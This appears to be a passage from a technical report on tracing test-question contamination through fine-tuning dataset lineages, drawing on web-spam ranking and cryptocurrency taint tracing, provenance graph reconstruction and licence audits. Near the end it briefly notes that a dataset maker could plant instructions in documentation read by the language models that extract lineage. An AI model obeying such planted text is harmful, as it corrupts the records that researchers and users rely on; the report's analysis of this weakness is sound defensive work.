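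Zhang and colleagues proposed calculating trust and suspicion together, so that a page receives less trust if it is already suspicious and less suspicion if it is already trusted. With equal weight on both, its incoming trust is multiplied by t/(t + d), where t is its current trust and d its current suspicion. In their eight-page example, TrustRank scored three of the four bad pages above good page 1, which was a seed, and Anti-Trust Rank gave a good page more suspicion than a bad one. The joint method separated all the good pages from all the bad ones. It also left less spam near the top of the rankings for both large collections than the other methods.

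### Which way suspicion flows between datasets

Applying these methods to datasets is an inference, and it is easy to get the direction of the arrows wrong. The maker of a dataset chooses its sources, just as the author of a web page chooses what to link to, so the equivalent of a link runs from the new dataset to its source. The arrows in a provenance graph run the other way, from the source to whatever someone made from it.

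Anti-Trust Rank sends suspicion from a bad page to the pages that link to it. In a provenance graph, suspicion moves forward along the arrows, from Omni-MATH to DeepScaleR and Big-Math, and from those to Caco-1.3M. TrustRank in its original direction would send trust from a respected dataset back to the sources its makers chose. That might be evidence of the sources' reputation, but it wouldn't help find inherited test questions.

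Trust could also spread forward, from sources known to be clean to the datasets made from them. More links from good sites make a web page more likely to be good, but a dataset with five clean parents can still inherit everything that is wrong with a sixth, tainted one. All of its parents need to be clean, and even then its maker may add new taint by using a flawed teacher model.

A link to spam is also only a clue about the page's author, whereas deriving one dataset from another can copy the bad material itself. Zhang and colleagues' adjustment would therefore be a poor fit for datasets, because a dataset's good reputation doesn't make a question in it any less leaked.

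Suspicion should spread more than one hop between datasets, because stopping after one would clear Caco-1.3M, which inherited many Omni-MATH questions at two hops. *Adversarial Web Search* describes a study by Guha and colleagues, who found that trust was worth spreading over many steps but distrust over only one. Their data came from people rating one another, though, and distrusting someone reveals little about the people they distrust.

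### Scoring in a single pass

Web graphs contain many loops. In the seven-page example, pages 2 and 3 link to each other, so each score depends on the other, and the computer has to repeat the calculation until the scores stop changing. Datasets shouldn't form loops, since a maker can only use data that already exists. A loop could appear if a maker updated a dataset with material from one of its descendants, but giving each version a separate node would remove it.

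Without loops, the calculation is short:

1. Give each flagged source a score of 1, and give 0 to every other dataset that has no parents.
2. Put the remaining datasets in an order in which each comes after all its parents.
3. Go through them once. For each dataset, combine its parents' scores into one number and multiply that by the decay factor.

The computer scores every parent before its children, so it calculates each score only once. The term (1 − α)d is also unnecessary, because in a graph without loops it would only multiply all the scores by the same constant. Suspicion can't be lost as it was in Kolda and Procopio's example either, because a dataset keeps its score whether or not anyone builds on it.

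When there are several flagged sources, it makes sense to run the calculation separately for each. A developer who plans to test a model on the AIME needs to know about AIME questions, and a high score caused by Omni-MATH would be a distraction. TrustRank scores from separate seed groups can be combined afterward because the score from a full set of seeds is a weighted average of the scores from its parts. Wu and colleagues use this property.

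Splitting has no place in this calculation, because copying a question into one dataset does not use it up for the next.

### Datasets with several parents

Most fine-tuning datasets have more than one parent, so the rule for combining scores matters. With a decay factor of 0.5, DeepScaleR and Big-Math each have a score of 0.5. The table gives Caco-1.3M's score under three rules, first with only these two parents and then with two hypothetical clean parents added.

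| Rule | Two tainted parents | Two tainted and two clean parents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The maximum depends only on the shortest route to the flagged source. This is right for benchmark coverage if the parents contain the same leaked questions. Suppose two parents each contain 30% of a benchmark and the new dataset copies both in full. Its coverage is still 30% if the two sets of questions are identical, but 60% if they don't overlap, in which case the sum is the better guide. The graph alone doesn't show how much they overlap.

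The sum can also count the same questions twice. One parent of SYNTHETIC-2 drew on Omni-MATH both directly and through DeepScaleR. The sum gives that parent a score of 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, while the maximum gives 0.5. Yet deduplication would remove the extra copy of any Omni-MATH question that arrived by both routes. Sums can also exceed 1. A dataset with three flagged parents would get 1.5 and appear worse than the flagged sources themselves. Limiting the sum to the score of the worst parent would prevent this, but it would give too low a score when two parents contain different halves of a benchmark.

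Averaging the parents' scores works when the score is the share of tainted rows, as long as the average is weighted by the number of rows each parent contributed. Suppose a maker combines 10,000 rows from a parent in which 1% of rows are tainted with 990,000 rows from a clean parent. The new dataset has 100 tainted rows in a million, or 0.01%. A plain average of the two parents gives 0.5%, fifty times too high. The weighted average gives the right answer only if the rows taken from each parent have the same share of tainted rows as the whole parent.

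Averaging is a bad choice for benchmark coverage because adding clean data lowers the score without removing any leaked questions. A maker could make a contaminated dataset look better by adding several tiny clean ones. The maximum is probably the safest of the three for a first search, because extra parents can't lower it and double counting can't raise it. However, it will underestimate contamination in datasets that collected different leaked questions from many places.

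### Careful curators and flagged sources

TrustRank works on the web because good sites usually avoid linking to spam. Applying it to datasets would require assuming that careful curators avoid flagged sources. But the Olmo developers, who decontaminated their data, still included the ZebraLogic questions that Spiesberger and colleagues found and drew on SYNTHETIC-2, a descendant of Omni-MATH.

These mistakes are harder to notice than a good site's link to spam. A visitor can open a linked page and see what it is, but a curator looking at a million mathematics problems has no easy way to recognise the few that came from a test. A problem may also have passed through several datasets and lost its original label. Benchmark questions are often excellent, so a curator who selects for quality may be more likely to keep them.

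A curator's reputation is therefore a poor reason to stop suspicion from spreading. For the web, Kolda and Procopio suggest removing all of a trusted site's outgoing links so that it can't receive any suspicion. This makes sense for a search engine, which links to spam without being spam. On a dataset graph, it would mean deleting the arrows into every dataset made by a trusted curator. If SYNTHETIC-2 were on the trusted list, its score for Omni-MATH would drop to zero, and so would the score of any dataset whose only route to Omni-MATH ran through SYNTHETIC-2.

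Their other suggestion, graduated trust, is more useful. It reduces the suspicion a site receives according to how trustworthy the site is. For datasets, the reduction could depend on what the maker did about the flagged source. If the maker searched for Omni-MATH questions and removed the matches, the dataset should get a lower suspicion score for Omni-MATH, but not for other benchmarks. The reduction should also depend on the search method, since word matching would miss most reworded questions.

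Suspicion can also spread too far. A dataset built from a few hundred rows of a flagged source might contain none of the bad ones, but it would get the same score as a full copy. Only 20 original sources supply almost all of Huang and colleagues' training problems, so a fault in one of the larger sources would put many datasets under suspicion. The ranking of those datasets would then depend heavily on the decay factor, which is a guess until someone compares it with contamination along real lineages.

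The same concentration makes human checking more practical than it was on the web. Gyöngyi and colleagues examined 1,250 sites to find 178 seeds, and still couldn't rank 43% of the web. A team could inspect 20 sources fairly thoroughly, starting with those that have the most descendants. The inspection would reveal faults present at the start of each lineage, but not those that later makers or their teachers added.

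### Datasets with no recorded parents

A dataset with no recorded parents scores zero whether trust or suspicion flows along the arrows, unless someone has chosen it as a seed. That zero reflects only a lack of information, but it makes the dataset look doubtful when trust flows from clean sources and clean when suspicion flows from flagged ones.

Some of these datasets are original, such as a set of problems that teachers wrote by hand. Others were built from datasets that their makers didn't mention. A copy of Omni-MATH published under a new name with no description would get a suspicion score of 0, while a dataset that lists Omni-MATH as a source would get 0.5. Publishing such scores could therefore discourage makers from documenting their data.

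Gyöngyi and colleagues could accept a large unranked group because few people would see those sites in search results. A dataset without recorded parents, however, can be popular and have many descendants, all of which would inherit its undeserved score of zero.

An alternative is to give undocumented datasets a neutral starting score. Before spreading any trust, Gyöngyi and colleagues consider a baseline that gives 1/2 to every page the expert hasn't checked. Any such score would be arbitrary for datasets, though. With a decay factor of 0.5, a suspicion score of 1/2 would put every undocumented dataset level with DeepScaleR, which is known to contain Omni-MATH questions, and above Caco-1.3M.

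It would be better to keep "unknown" as a separate label and pass it down the graph with the score. A dataset with one parent at 0.5 and two undocumented parents would then score 0.25 under the maximum rule, with a note that two of its three parents are undocumented. The 0.25 would be a minimum, because tracing those parents might raise the score but couldn't lower it. Until someone works out where the undocumented parents came from, the only way to check them is to compare their text with the flagged source.

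## How is stolen cryptocurrency traced, and why does copied data behave differently?

Bitcoin transactions appear in a public record called the blockchain. Anyone can follow stolen coins from one payment to the next, so researchers have far more experience tracing taint through payments than through datasets. Their main difficulty is deciding how to assign the taint when stolen coins mix with clean ones.

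### How a transaction mixes coins

A Bitcoin wallet holds the keys to unspent outputs of earlier transactions. To pay someone, the owner uses one or more of these outputs as inputs to a new transaction, which creates new outputs. The owner has to spend each input whole. *Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2020) gives the example of a man who wants to pay 0.5 bitcoin but has a single output worth 50. His transaction creates an output of 0.5 for the recipient and another of 49.5, which goes back to him as change.

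Suppose a wallet contains seven clean coins and three stolen ones, and the owner joins them in a transaction that pays nine coins to a seller and returns one as change. Ten coins go in and ten come out, ignoring the small fee, but nothing in the transaction shows which output received the stolen ones. Investigators need a rule for that, and there are three main ones:

- Poison treats every output as fully tainted if any input was.
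- Haircut gives every output the same share of taint as the inputs had together, which is 30% here.
- First-in-first-out fills the outputs in the order in which the transaction lists its inputs. If the clean coins come first, they make up seven of the seller's nine coins. The other two are stolen, and so is the change.

*Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (Tironsakkul, Maarek and colleagues, 2019) works through this transaction with the clean coins listed first. The last row of the table shows the result when the owner lists the stolen coins first.

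| Rule | Tainted coins in the payment of 9 | Tainted coins in the change of 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Haircut | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| First-in-first-out, clean coins first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| First-in-first-out, stolen coins first | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Möser, Böhme and Breuker, in *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions* (2014), defined two ways to blacklist stolen coins, called poison and haircut. Blacklisting thieves' addresses, which are like account numbers, would achieve little because a thief can immediately create a new address and move the coins there, so the taint has to follow the coins. In one of their examples, seven stolen bitcoins mix with 13 clean ones over several transactions. Under poison all 20 become worthless, while under haircut the total loss stays at seven.

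### Why poison and haircut reach almost everyone

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues applied poison and haircut to a couple of major thefts from 2014. By 2017, more than 90% of the wallets active on the network were tainted. Haircut taints every output that poison does, only less heavily, so it doesn't reduce the number of tainted wallets. If the law required every holder to give up the stolen fraction, the effect would be much like a tax on all bitcoin users.

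*Effective Cryptocurrency Regulation Through Blacklisting* (Möser and Narayanan, 2019) traced payments made in response to blackmail emails through the blockchain up to June 2019. The poison method tainted 22.6 million outputs, haircut tainted 7.6 million, and first-in-first-out tainted 1,609. In theory, haircut should have tainted as many outputs as poison, but many of the tainted shares were so small that they rounded to zero.

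A hop-based score for datasets reaches as far as the poison method, because halving the score at each hop never brings it to zero. Someone would still have to choose a cut-off.

### The case for first-in-first-out

*Making Bitcoin Legal* (Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, 2018) takes its first-in-first-out rule from Clayton's case, an English court decision of 1816. A bank had failed, and the outcome depended on which deposits in an account matched which later withdrawals. The judge decided that each withdrawal used up the oldest deposits first. Courts in many other countries have since adopted the rule.

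Besides its legal standing, the rule has two practical advantages. The amount of taint stays constant and doesn't thin out across the network. Investigators can also run the rule backward, from a coin that someone has just offered them to the transactions that created each part of it. Haircut loses that information when it blends the inputs.

The same group compared haircut and first-in-first-out tracing on the 2012 theft of 46,653 bitcoins from Linode, a web hosting company. In *Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018), haircut taints 93% of all addresses and first-in-first-out taints 1.35%. Their earlier paper gives almost 5% and 0.67% for the same theft, although both analyses run to 2016. The percentages imply that the earlier analysis covered about 55 million addresses and the later one about 18 million, which explains only part of the gap between the papers. First-in-first-out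 tainted far fewer addresses both times, but the ratio was about 7 to 1 in the earlier paper and 69 to 1 in *Bitcoin Redux*, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Critics point out that whoever creates a transaction chooses the order of its inputs and outputs. As the table shows, a thief who lists the stolen coins first can pass all of them to the seller and keep a clean coin as change. Möser and Narayanan therefore classify the rule as open to manipulation, unlike poison and haircut.

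Tironsakkul and colleagues also used two real thefts to compare first-in-first-out with last-in-first-out and with a rule that sends the taint to the largest outputs. Each rule tainted a considerable number of transactions that the others left clean. Nobody could say which rule was right, because there is no agreed way to measure their accuracy.

English law doesn't insist on first-in-first-out either. In 2024 the High Court dismissed a fraud victim's claim against Bitkub, a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers trade coins for ordinary money. According to Holmes and Valkov's *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges*, the court accepted that claimants may use other tracing methods, but the claim failed because of its expert evidence. The expert said he had used first-in-first-out but had not, according to Cooley's *D’Aloia v. Persons Unknown &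 Others*.

First-in-first-out is best understood as a convention for deciding who bears a loss. Coins inside a transaction are interchangeable, so there may be no fact about where the stolen ones went.

### How investigators score indirect exposure

Möser and colleagues also proposed a risk score that shrinks with distance. It looks at the transactions behind a payment and measures how much of their value came from newly created coins, which have no history and so are unlikely to be stolen:

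X = Σ (1/2^(i−1)) × C(i)/V(i), for i from 1 to 10

Here V(i) is the total value of the transactions i steps back, and C(i) is the part of that value that was newly created. The weight halves at each step, so transactions ten steps back count for 1/512 as much as those one step back. A higher score means lower risk. The method resembles TrustRank with new coins as the good seeds and a decay factor of 0.5.

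The researchers chose the factor of one half without measuring it. They found only three thefts with usable data, too few to calibrate a model. In two of the thefts, the stolen coins scored lower than a comparison group, as they should. In the third, the stolen coins scored higher (0.103 against 0.058), perhaps because the victim had created many of them.

Staff of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, made a more recent proposal. *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring funds from 0 (dirty) to 100 (clean). Funds are directly tainted if they link straight to an address on a list of known offenders, and indirectly tainted if the link runs through other addresses or several transactions. Exchanges and banks would compare the score with a threshold when someone tried to exchange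 the coins for ordinary money. The proposal doesn't specify how much an extra step should improve the score, and it leaves the threshold to each country's authorities.

Companies already sell risk scores to exchanges but keep their methods secret. When Anderson and colleagues bought some reports to test them, one rated a partly stolen coin "medium risk", with two unexplained figures of 64% and 11%. Another company gave no scam alert for a main address of Cryptolocker, well-known software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom.

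None of this is good evidence for a fixed discount per hop, and thieves could easily exploit one. Suppose a thief moves stolen coins through ten new addresses without mixing them with anything. Under poison, haircut and first-in-first-out, they would still count as completely stolen, but a decay factor of 0.5 would cut their suspicion score to about 0.001. Thieves do move coins like this. In the Bitkub case, *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, the judge accepted that one controlling mind was behind at least twelve successive hops, with the money sometimes spending only seconds in a wallet. Möser and colleagues warned that people would shuttle coins between their own accounts if this improved the score.

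Someone could do the same with a dataset by republishing it unchanged under several names, each copied from the one before. More often it would happen by accident, when people re-upload a dataset in a new format. Either way, the extra hops would lower the score without removing any leaked questions.

### Copying does not conserve taint

*Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that a Bitcoin transaction's inputs must be worth at least as much as the payment. Nobody can spend the same coin twice, so three stolen coins remain three however often they change hands. The haircut and first-in-first-out tracing methods rely on this fixed total.

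Information differs from cryptocurrency because many people can have it at once. The judge in *D'Aloia* noted that one person's ownership of a cryptoasset prevents anyone else from owning it, whereas knowing the postcode of the court building doesn't stop other people from learning it.

Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, so the total number of leaked questions can grow. Suppose a source contains 100 leaked questions and 19 makers each copy all of them. The source still has its 100, and the new datasets have another 1,900 between them. Unlike stolen coins, taint can also disappear. If another maker merges two of the copies and deduplicates the result, 200 leaked questions become 100, and a maker who recognises them can delete them all. Because the total can rise or fall at any hop, a rule that holds it constant would usually be wrong.

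Haircut's percentage can still be used to estimate corpus share when a maker samples rows at random. Suppose 300 of a dataset's 1,000 rows are the complete set of questions from a benchmark. A random half would contain about 150 of the questions in 500 rows. Its corpus share would still be about 30%, as haircut predicts, but its benchmark coverage would fall from 100% to about 50%. The estimate is less reliable when makers select rows for quality, which may favour test questions. Whether a lower share does less harm has to be tested by experiment.

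TrustRank's splitting of scores among copies has the same flaw as treating data like coins. If 19 datasets copy a flagged source, splitting with a decay factor of 0.85 gives each a score of 0.85/19, or about 0.045. A dataset that is the only copy of an equally bad source would get 0.85. Yet each of these 20 copies contains every leaked question from its source, so a model trained on any one of them is exposed to all of those questions, however many other copies exist.

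Splitting would also change the scores of datasets that nobody had altered. If someone made a twentieth copy of the first source, the scores of the other 19 would each drop to 0.0425. Splitting would therefore give the lowest scores to copies of the most widely copied sources, whose faults can reach the most models. Anti-Trust Rank also divides its scores, so it has the same problem.

Splitting is used on the web because authors take less care over long lists of links. That reason doesn't apply to copied data either, because the number of people who copy a benchmark doesn't indicate how carefully any of them checked it.

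### Shuffled rows and missing records

First-in-first-out tracing requires an order, which Bitcoin provides by listing each transaction's inputs and outputs in sequence. Developers commonly shuffle training data, so a row's position doesn't indicate its source. Suppose a developer combines 300 tainted rows with 700 clean ones, shuffles them, and publishes 900 for training and 100 for testing. On average, the training set would contain 270 tainted rows and the test set 30, but first-in-first-out could assign the test set anywhere from 0 to 100, depending on which source came first.

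Datasets don't really need such a convention. Unlike a coin, a leaked question has its own text, so it is either in a particular file or not. It may be hard to tell which if someone has reworded the question, but an arbitrary rule about order wouldn't help.

A bigger problem is that copying data doesn't automatically create a record. A Bitcoin transaction is valid only if it points to the outputs it spends, so each payment is linked to earlier transactions. A dataset works just as well if its maker never names a source, so a derivation enters the provenance graph only if someone writes it down or reconstructs it later.

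Payment records have gaps too. Anderson and colleagues found that many exchanges move coins between their customers' accounts in private ledgers, which leaves no trace on the blockchain. In *D'Aloia*, Bitkub had swept the stolen funds into a shared wallet. The judgment quotes an earlier case in which hundreds of transactions an hour through a similar wallet had made tracing close to impossible. The investigator can at least see where the trail stops, whereas there may be no sign that anything is missing when a dataset's maker omits a source.

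Möser and Narayanan argue that a public blacklist would also lead users to check coins before accepting them, to avoid any that an exchange will refuse. Dataset makers have less reason to check for leaked test questions, which don't make a dataset harder to share and may even make it more popular by raising the scores of models trained on it.

### What still carries over

The poison rule can still serve as a warning for datasets because it requires only the links between them, while the other rules also require the amount of taint passed along each link. Möser and Narayanan point out that if a cryptocurrency hid transaction amounts, poison would be the only one of these rules that could still be applied. The same is true for someone who knows a dataset's sources but not how many rows came from each.

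A poison warning is a reason to check a dataset before using it, but not to throw it away, since its maker may have taken only clean rows from the contaminated source. Even one illegal image is unacceptable, so a warning about illegal images should lead to a check no matter how many hops away the source is.

Investigators use a similar two-step approach for mixers, services that take in customers' coins and pay out unrelated ones to hide where the money came from. *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (Tironsakkul, Maarek and colleagues, 2020) extended the poison method from single transactions to whole addresses, so that every coin an address ever held became suspect. This flagged a great many innocent transactions, so the researchers then filtered the results by features such as size. A withdrawal should be slightly smaller than the deposit because the mixer takes a fee. The equivalent for datasets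 would be to list every descendant of a flagged source, then search those datasets for the source's questions using the more compute-intensive comparisons by meaning.

Tracing single items also carries over to datasets. One bitcoin consists of 100 million units called satoshis, and first-in-first-out follows each one separately. Rows are easier to follow, provided that each keeps a permanent identifier when a maker copies it. If a million-row dataset contains 500 rows from a flagged benchmark, a search for the benchmark's identifiers would find only those 500. It would find them after any number of hops and in any order, without a decay factor. For a million rows, 40-character codes like those Huang and colleagues computed would take up about 40 megabytes.

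The identifier would have to be a label that travels with the row, because a code computed from the text changes whenever the text does. A maker who reworded a question could give the new version its own identifier and also record the old one, much as a transaction points to the outputs it spends. A question fused from two others would list both parents. If either parent came from a flagged source, it would make sense to apply the poison rule to that one row and check it. This depends on every maker keeping the labels. If one published only the questions and answers, nobody downstream could use the labels to trace those rows back to their sources.

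## Can the derivation history of datasets be reconstructed?

A hop-based score needs a provenance graph, but dataset makers don't keep one, so someone has to reconstruct it afterwards. Li and colleagues did this by having language models read what makers had written about their datasets.

### Reading the documentation

They started with 83 popular text datasets for fine-tuning, covering mathematics, code, science and general conversation. For each dataset, their software goes through these steps:

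1. **Validation.** It checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets and models. It takes the release date from the upload or the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier.
2. **Collecting documents.** A language model reads the dataset's description page and follows its links to papers, code repositories and blog posts.
3. **Extracting sources.** Several models look for datasets that went into making this one, ignoring any that the documents mention only as a benchmark or a comparison. For each source they record its name, the kind of derivation, a confidence level and the supporting evidence.
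4. **Resolving names.** Another model merges these records and matches informal names to exact Hugging Face identifiers. It deletes edges whose source is newer than the dataset, along with doubtful claims that lack evidence.
5. **Recursion.** Each source joins the queue, and the software traces its sources in turn. A line ends at a dataset that has no identifiable sources or dates from before 2020.
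6. **Human review.** Experts check the edges that the models were unsure about.

The result was a graph of 430 datasets and 971 edges. In the table below, depth is the number of generations of recorded sources behind a dataset. The counts add up to more than 430 because some datasets belong to several fields.

| Field | Datasets | Average depth | No recorded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% |
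| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% |
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% |

Makers of mathematics datasets tend to refine one another's work. hendrycks_math, a collection of competition problems, has 19 direct descendants, and NuminaMath-CoT, which was built from similar older datasets, has 13. Makers of general datasets more often combine material from many sources in a single step. OmniThought, the deepest dataset that Li and colleagues list, has nine generations of ancestors. With a decay factor of 0.5, a fault in the earliest generation would give OmniThought a score of about 0.002.

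### How accurate is the graph?

Li and colleagues don't report what share of their edges are correct or how many real ones they missed, but they did confirm some of the overlaps that the graph predicted. According to the graph, the dataset open-instruct-v1 included self_instruct both directly and through a third dataset. When they compared complete rows, they found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. A similar double route into Fast-Math-R1-SFT produced 5.30% redundancy. These checks support the edges involved, but they can't reveal edges missing from the graph.

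Some edges are almost certainly missing. The graph has 212 datasets with no recorded sources, nearly half the total. Many may be original, but the 31 that Li and colleagues name include openr1_hard, nemotron_science_lf_filtered and GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, whose names strongly suggest a selection from OpenR1, a filtered version of Nemotron data and a cleaned version of GPT4-LLM. Another of the 31, Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT, also appears in the paper's list of datasets with overlapping sources, so it must have sources.

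Dates can also be wrong. The paper dates FineWeb, a very large collection of web text, to September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024. The software deletes any edge whose source is newer than the dataset, so dating a dataset too early can remove its real sources. The early date can also allow an impossible edge from FineWeb to an older dataset.

The same laboratory had published an earlier version of the graph in *OpenDataArena*, four months before. The two are nearly the same size, but their depths are very different:

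| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting datasets | 70 | 83 |
| Datasets in the graph | 411 | 430 |
| Edges | 941 | 971 |
| Average depth, mathematics | 5.18 | 2.92 |
| Average depth, general | 4.83 | 1.05 |
| Greatest depth listed | 11 | 9 |

Neither paper explains the change. The earlier averages may cover only the starting datasets, which would make them higher, but that wouldn't account for the drop in the greatest depth. *OpenDataArena* also lists 435 sources for one dataset, more than there are datasets in the whole graph, presumably because it counts a source once for every path that leads to it. With a decay factor of 0.5, two extra hops cut a score to a quarter of its value. The existence of a path between two datasets is therefore better evidence than its exact length.

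Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't recover a source that a dataset's maker failed to mention or chose to conceal. This is the biggest limitation, and better software can't fix it. A milder problem is that edges labelled "direct inclusion" may involve some rewriting. A score that assumes copying passes on more taint than rewriting could therefore be too high.

### Matching the items themselves

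Huang and colleagues traced individual problems by their text and meaning, which let them find undocumented reuse. They report that later datasets had reused a substantial part of two of their main sources without explicit attribution. Software that only reads documentation would miss those links. After this tracing, 4,074 of about 1.45 million problems had no known source, and two sources, Chinese school exercises and olympiad problems, supplied 44% of the total.

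Reconstructing the derivation history took much manual work, even though the study covered only five source collections and 13 training datasets, all in mathematics. Older datasets were often nested inside one another, and the researchers had to read the original papers to separate them. Some of those papers and datasets have disappeared, so the researchers could trace the history back only to about 2014.

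Item matching also finds a problem's origin more easily than the route it took. Suppose the same problem appears in NuminaMath-CoT, then in DeepScaleR, and later in a third dataset. The third dataset's maker could have copied it from either of the other two, and the text would be identical. The route hardly matters for removing leaked questions, but a hop-based score depends on it.

Documentation and matching work best together. Documentation can link a dataset to a source it no longer resembles, and matching can test whether a documented link is real. A large overlap between two datasets with no documented link is a good reason to check whether one was derived from the other, although both may have copied from the same source.

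### What licence audits show about the records

Whether people keep copyright notices is another sign of how well they keep records. Many licences let anyone copy a work as long as they keep its copyright notice. If people lose this legally required notice, they probably lose voluntary lists of sources at least as often.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections. Of the Hugging Face licence labels they analysed, 66% put the dataset in a different category of permitted use from the one its author had chosen, often a more permissive one. Across the collections, 72% of the datasets had no licence specified on the sites that hosted them. By searching papers and repositories by hand, the researchers cut that share to 30%, which shows that much of the missing information existed outside the places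 a user would normally look.

More recent figures suggest that the records are still poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) began with all 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% listed any training datasets, and 29.6% named the model they were built from. Among models that at least one user had liked, together with their ancestors, about 26% had a traceable training dataset, listed either on their own page or on an ancestor's. The researchers could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names to a real dataset.

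From these records they assembled 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. They found 58 cases of a model trained on one of the few datasets that had both a full licence text and a copyright notice. The model kept the dataset's notice in 16 of these cases, or 28%. Applications kept the notice of a properly documented model in only 5.75% of 2,104 cases. The search looked for the notice's exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, so it would miss a rephrased credit. The sample of 58 is also small, and none of the chains links one dataset to another.

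A follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced licence terms along 232,270 such chains. In 62.3% of them, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. Sharealike licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, reached the application in only 4.7% of the chains that started with one. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, did so in 95.1%.

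The study's main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that at least 1,656 applications use. It is labelled with a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 listed training datasets have no declared licence and three have sharealike terms. Another example, Books3, was a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under a permissive licence, which did not show where the books came from.

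The audits show that a label on a dataset or model is weak evidence of its history, even when its makers have named their sources. Both audits could follow only models whose makers had listed their data, and nobody knows whether the other 93% would look better or worse. A changed label doesn't necessarily break the law, since courts haven't settled whether the licences on training data apply to models trained on it.

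Improving the records may not take much work. In the second study, Jewitt and colleagues found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had trained on unlicensed data. Documenting the licences of a few heavily used datasets would therefore repair a large share of the chains, and recording their missing parents probably would too. Website design may also matter. In the first study, 74.2% of the GitHub applications had complete licence documentation, compared with 2.3% of the Hugging Face datasets. GitHub users conventionally add a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users usually put only a label on the description page.

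### How missing edges add up

A path through the graph is complete only if the records include every edge in it. If each edge is recorded independently with probability p, a path of n edges is complete with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, a four-edge path is complete with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of such paths would be missing at least one edge.

| Chance of recording each edge | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 9 hops |
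|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 24% | 4% |

Nobody has measured p for dataset graphs, and 0.9 may well be too high. In the first licence audit, Jewitt and colleagues could resolve only 81% of the dataset names that people had listed. At that rate, a four-hop path would be fully traceable about 44% of the time.

A link between two datasets is more likely to survive gaps in documentation if more than one route connects them. Caco-1.3M, for example, is two hops from Omni-MATH through both DeepScaleR and Big-Math. If each edge is documented independently with probability p = 0.9, the chance that at least one route survives is 1 − (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.96. But omissions tend to occur together, because a maker who writes no documentation leaves out every parent. If each of the three makers independently has a 0.9 chance of listing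 all their sources and otherwise lists none, Caco-1.3M stays connected only when its own maker and at least one of the other two list theirs, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89.

A missing edge can also make two connected datasets appear farther apart than they are. SYNTHETIC-2 is two hops from Omni-MATH through a parent that used Omni-MATH directly, and three hops through DeepScaleR. If the edge from Omni-MATH to that parent is missing and the others are intact, which happens about 7% of the time at p = 0.9, the distance in the graph is three. With a decay factor of 0.5, this halves the score although the data is the same.

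With the maximum rule, a missing edge can lower a dataset's suspicion score but never raise it, so such omissions make tainted datasets look cleaner.

### False edges and dishonest records

False edges make datasets look closer to contaminated sources than they are. A dataset's description might mention Omni-MATH because its maker removed all the Omni-MATH questions. Software that misread the description would add an edge from the benchmark to the dataset, penalising the dataset for having been decontaminated. If this happened to NuminaMath-CoT, the error would spread to its 13 direct descendants and everything made from them.

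If people began choosing datasets by their scores, some makers would try to improve their scores, most easily by omitting a contaminated parent dataset from the dataset's page. A page that lists two clean sources and omits a third doesn't look incomplete, so the dataset wouldn't get an "unknown" label.

A dataset's maker could also claim reputable parent datasets that contributed little or nothing. Like adding real clean data, this would lower a contamination score that averages over the parents, but not one that takes their maximum. It would also raise any score that passes trust down from respected datasets, and a long list of good sources might reassure a human reader.

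Human review might not catch these lies. Li and colleagues send low-confidence edges to experts, so experts would review an honest but vague description, while a clear false statement may pass as strong evidence. The maker could also mislead the models by putting instructions in the text they read. The paper reports no tests against deliberate deception.

Model graphs have a similar problem with false ancestry. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, mapped 908,449 models on Hugging Face and found licence risks or faulty metadata in 55.46% of them. For models listed under Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3 licence, one of their rules checks whether the graph shows descent from an official Llama model. A model could fail this check because its listed licence is wrong or because the graph is missing an edge.

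Comparing texts can expose some false claims about how a dataset was derived. If a maker says that a dataset includes another one unchanged, the two should share rows. If a teacher model wrote new answers to old questions, the questions should still match. The check is much weaker for newly generated problems, which may not resemble their seeds.

Finding an omitted parent is harder because the checker doesn't know which dataset to compare. But in mathematics, the checker could search the 20 sources that Huang and colleagues identified for a sample of the dataset's questions. This would catch a maker who had copied from one of those sources and hidden it, but probably not one who had also rewritten everything.

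### What disclosure laws require

Two recent laws require developers to publish information about their training data. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. Developers must name large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of a given type, such as text, but can describe smaller ones in general terms. They must also say whether they trained on AI-generated data and, if so, which general-purpose models on the market produced it.

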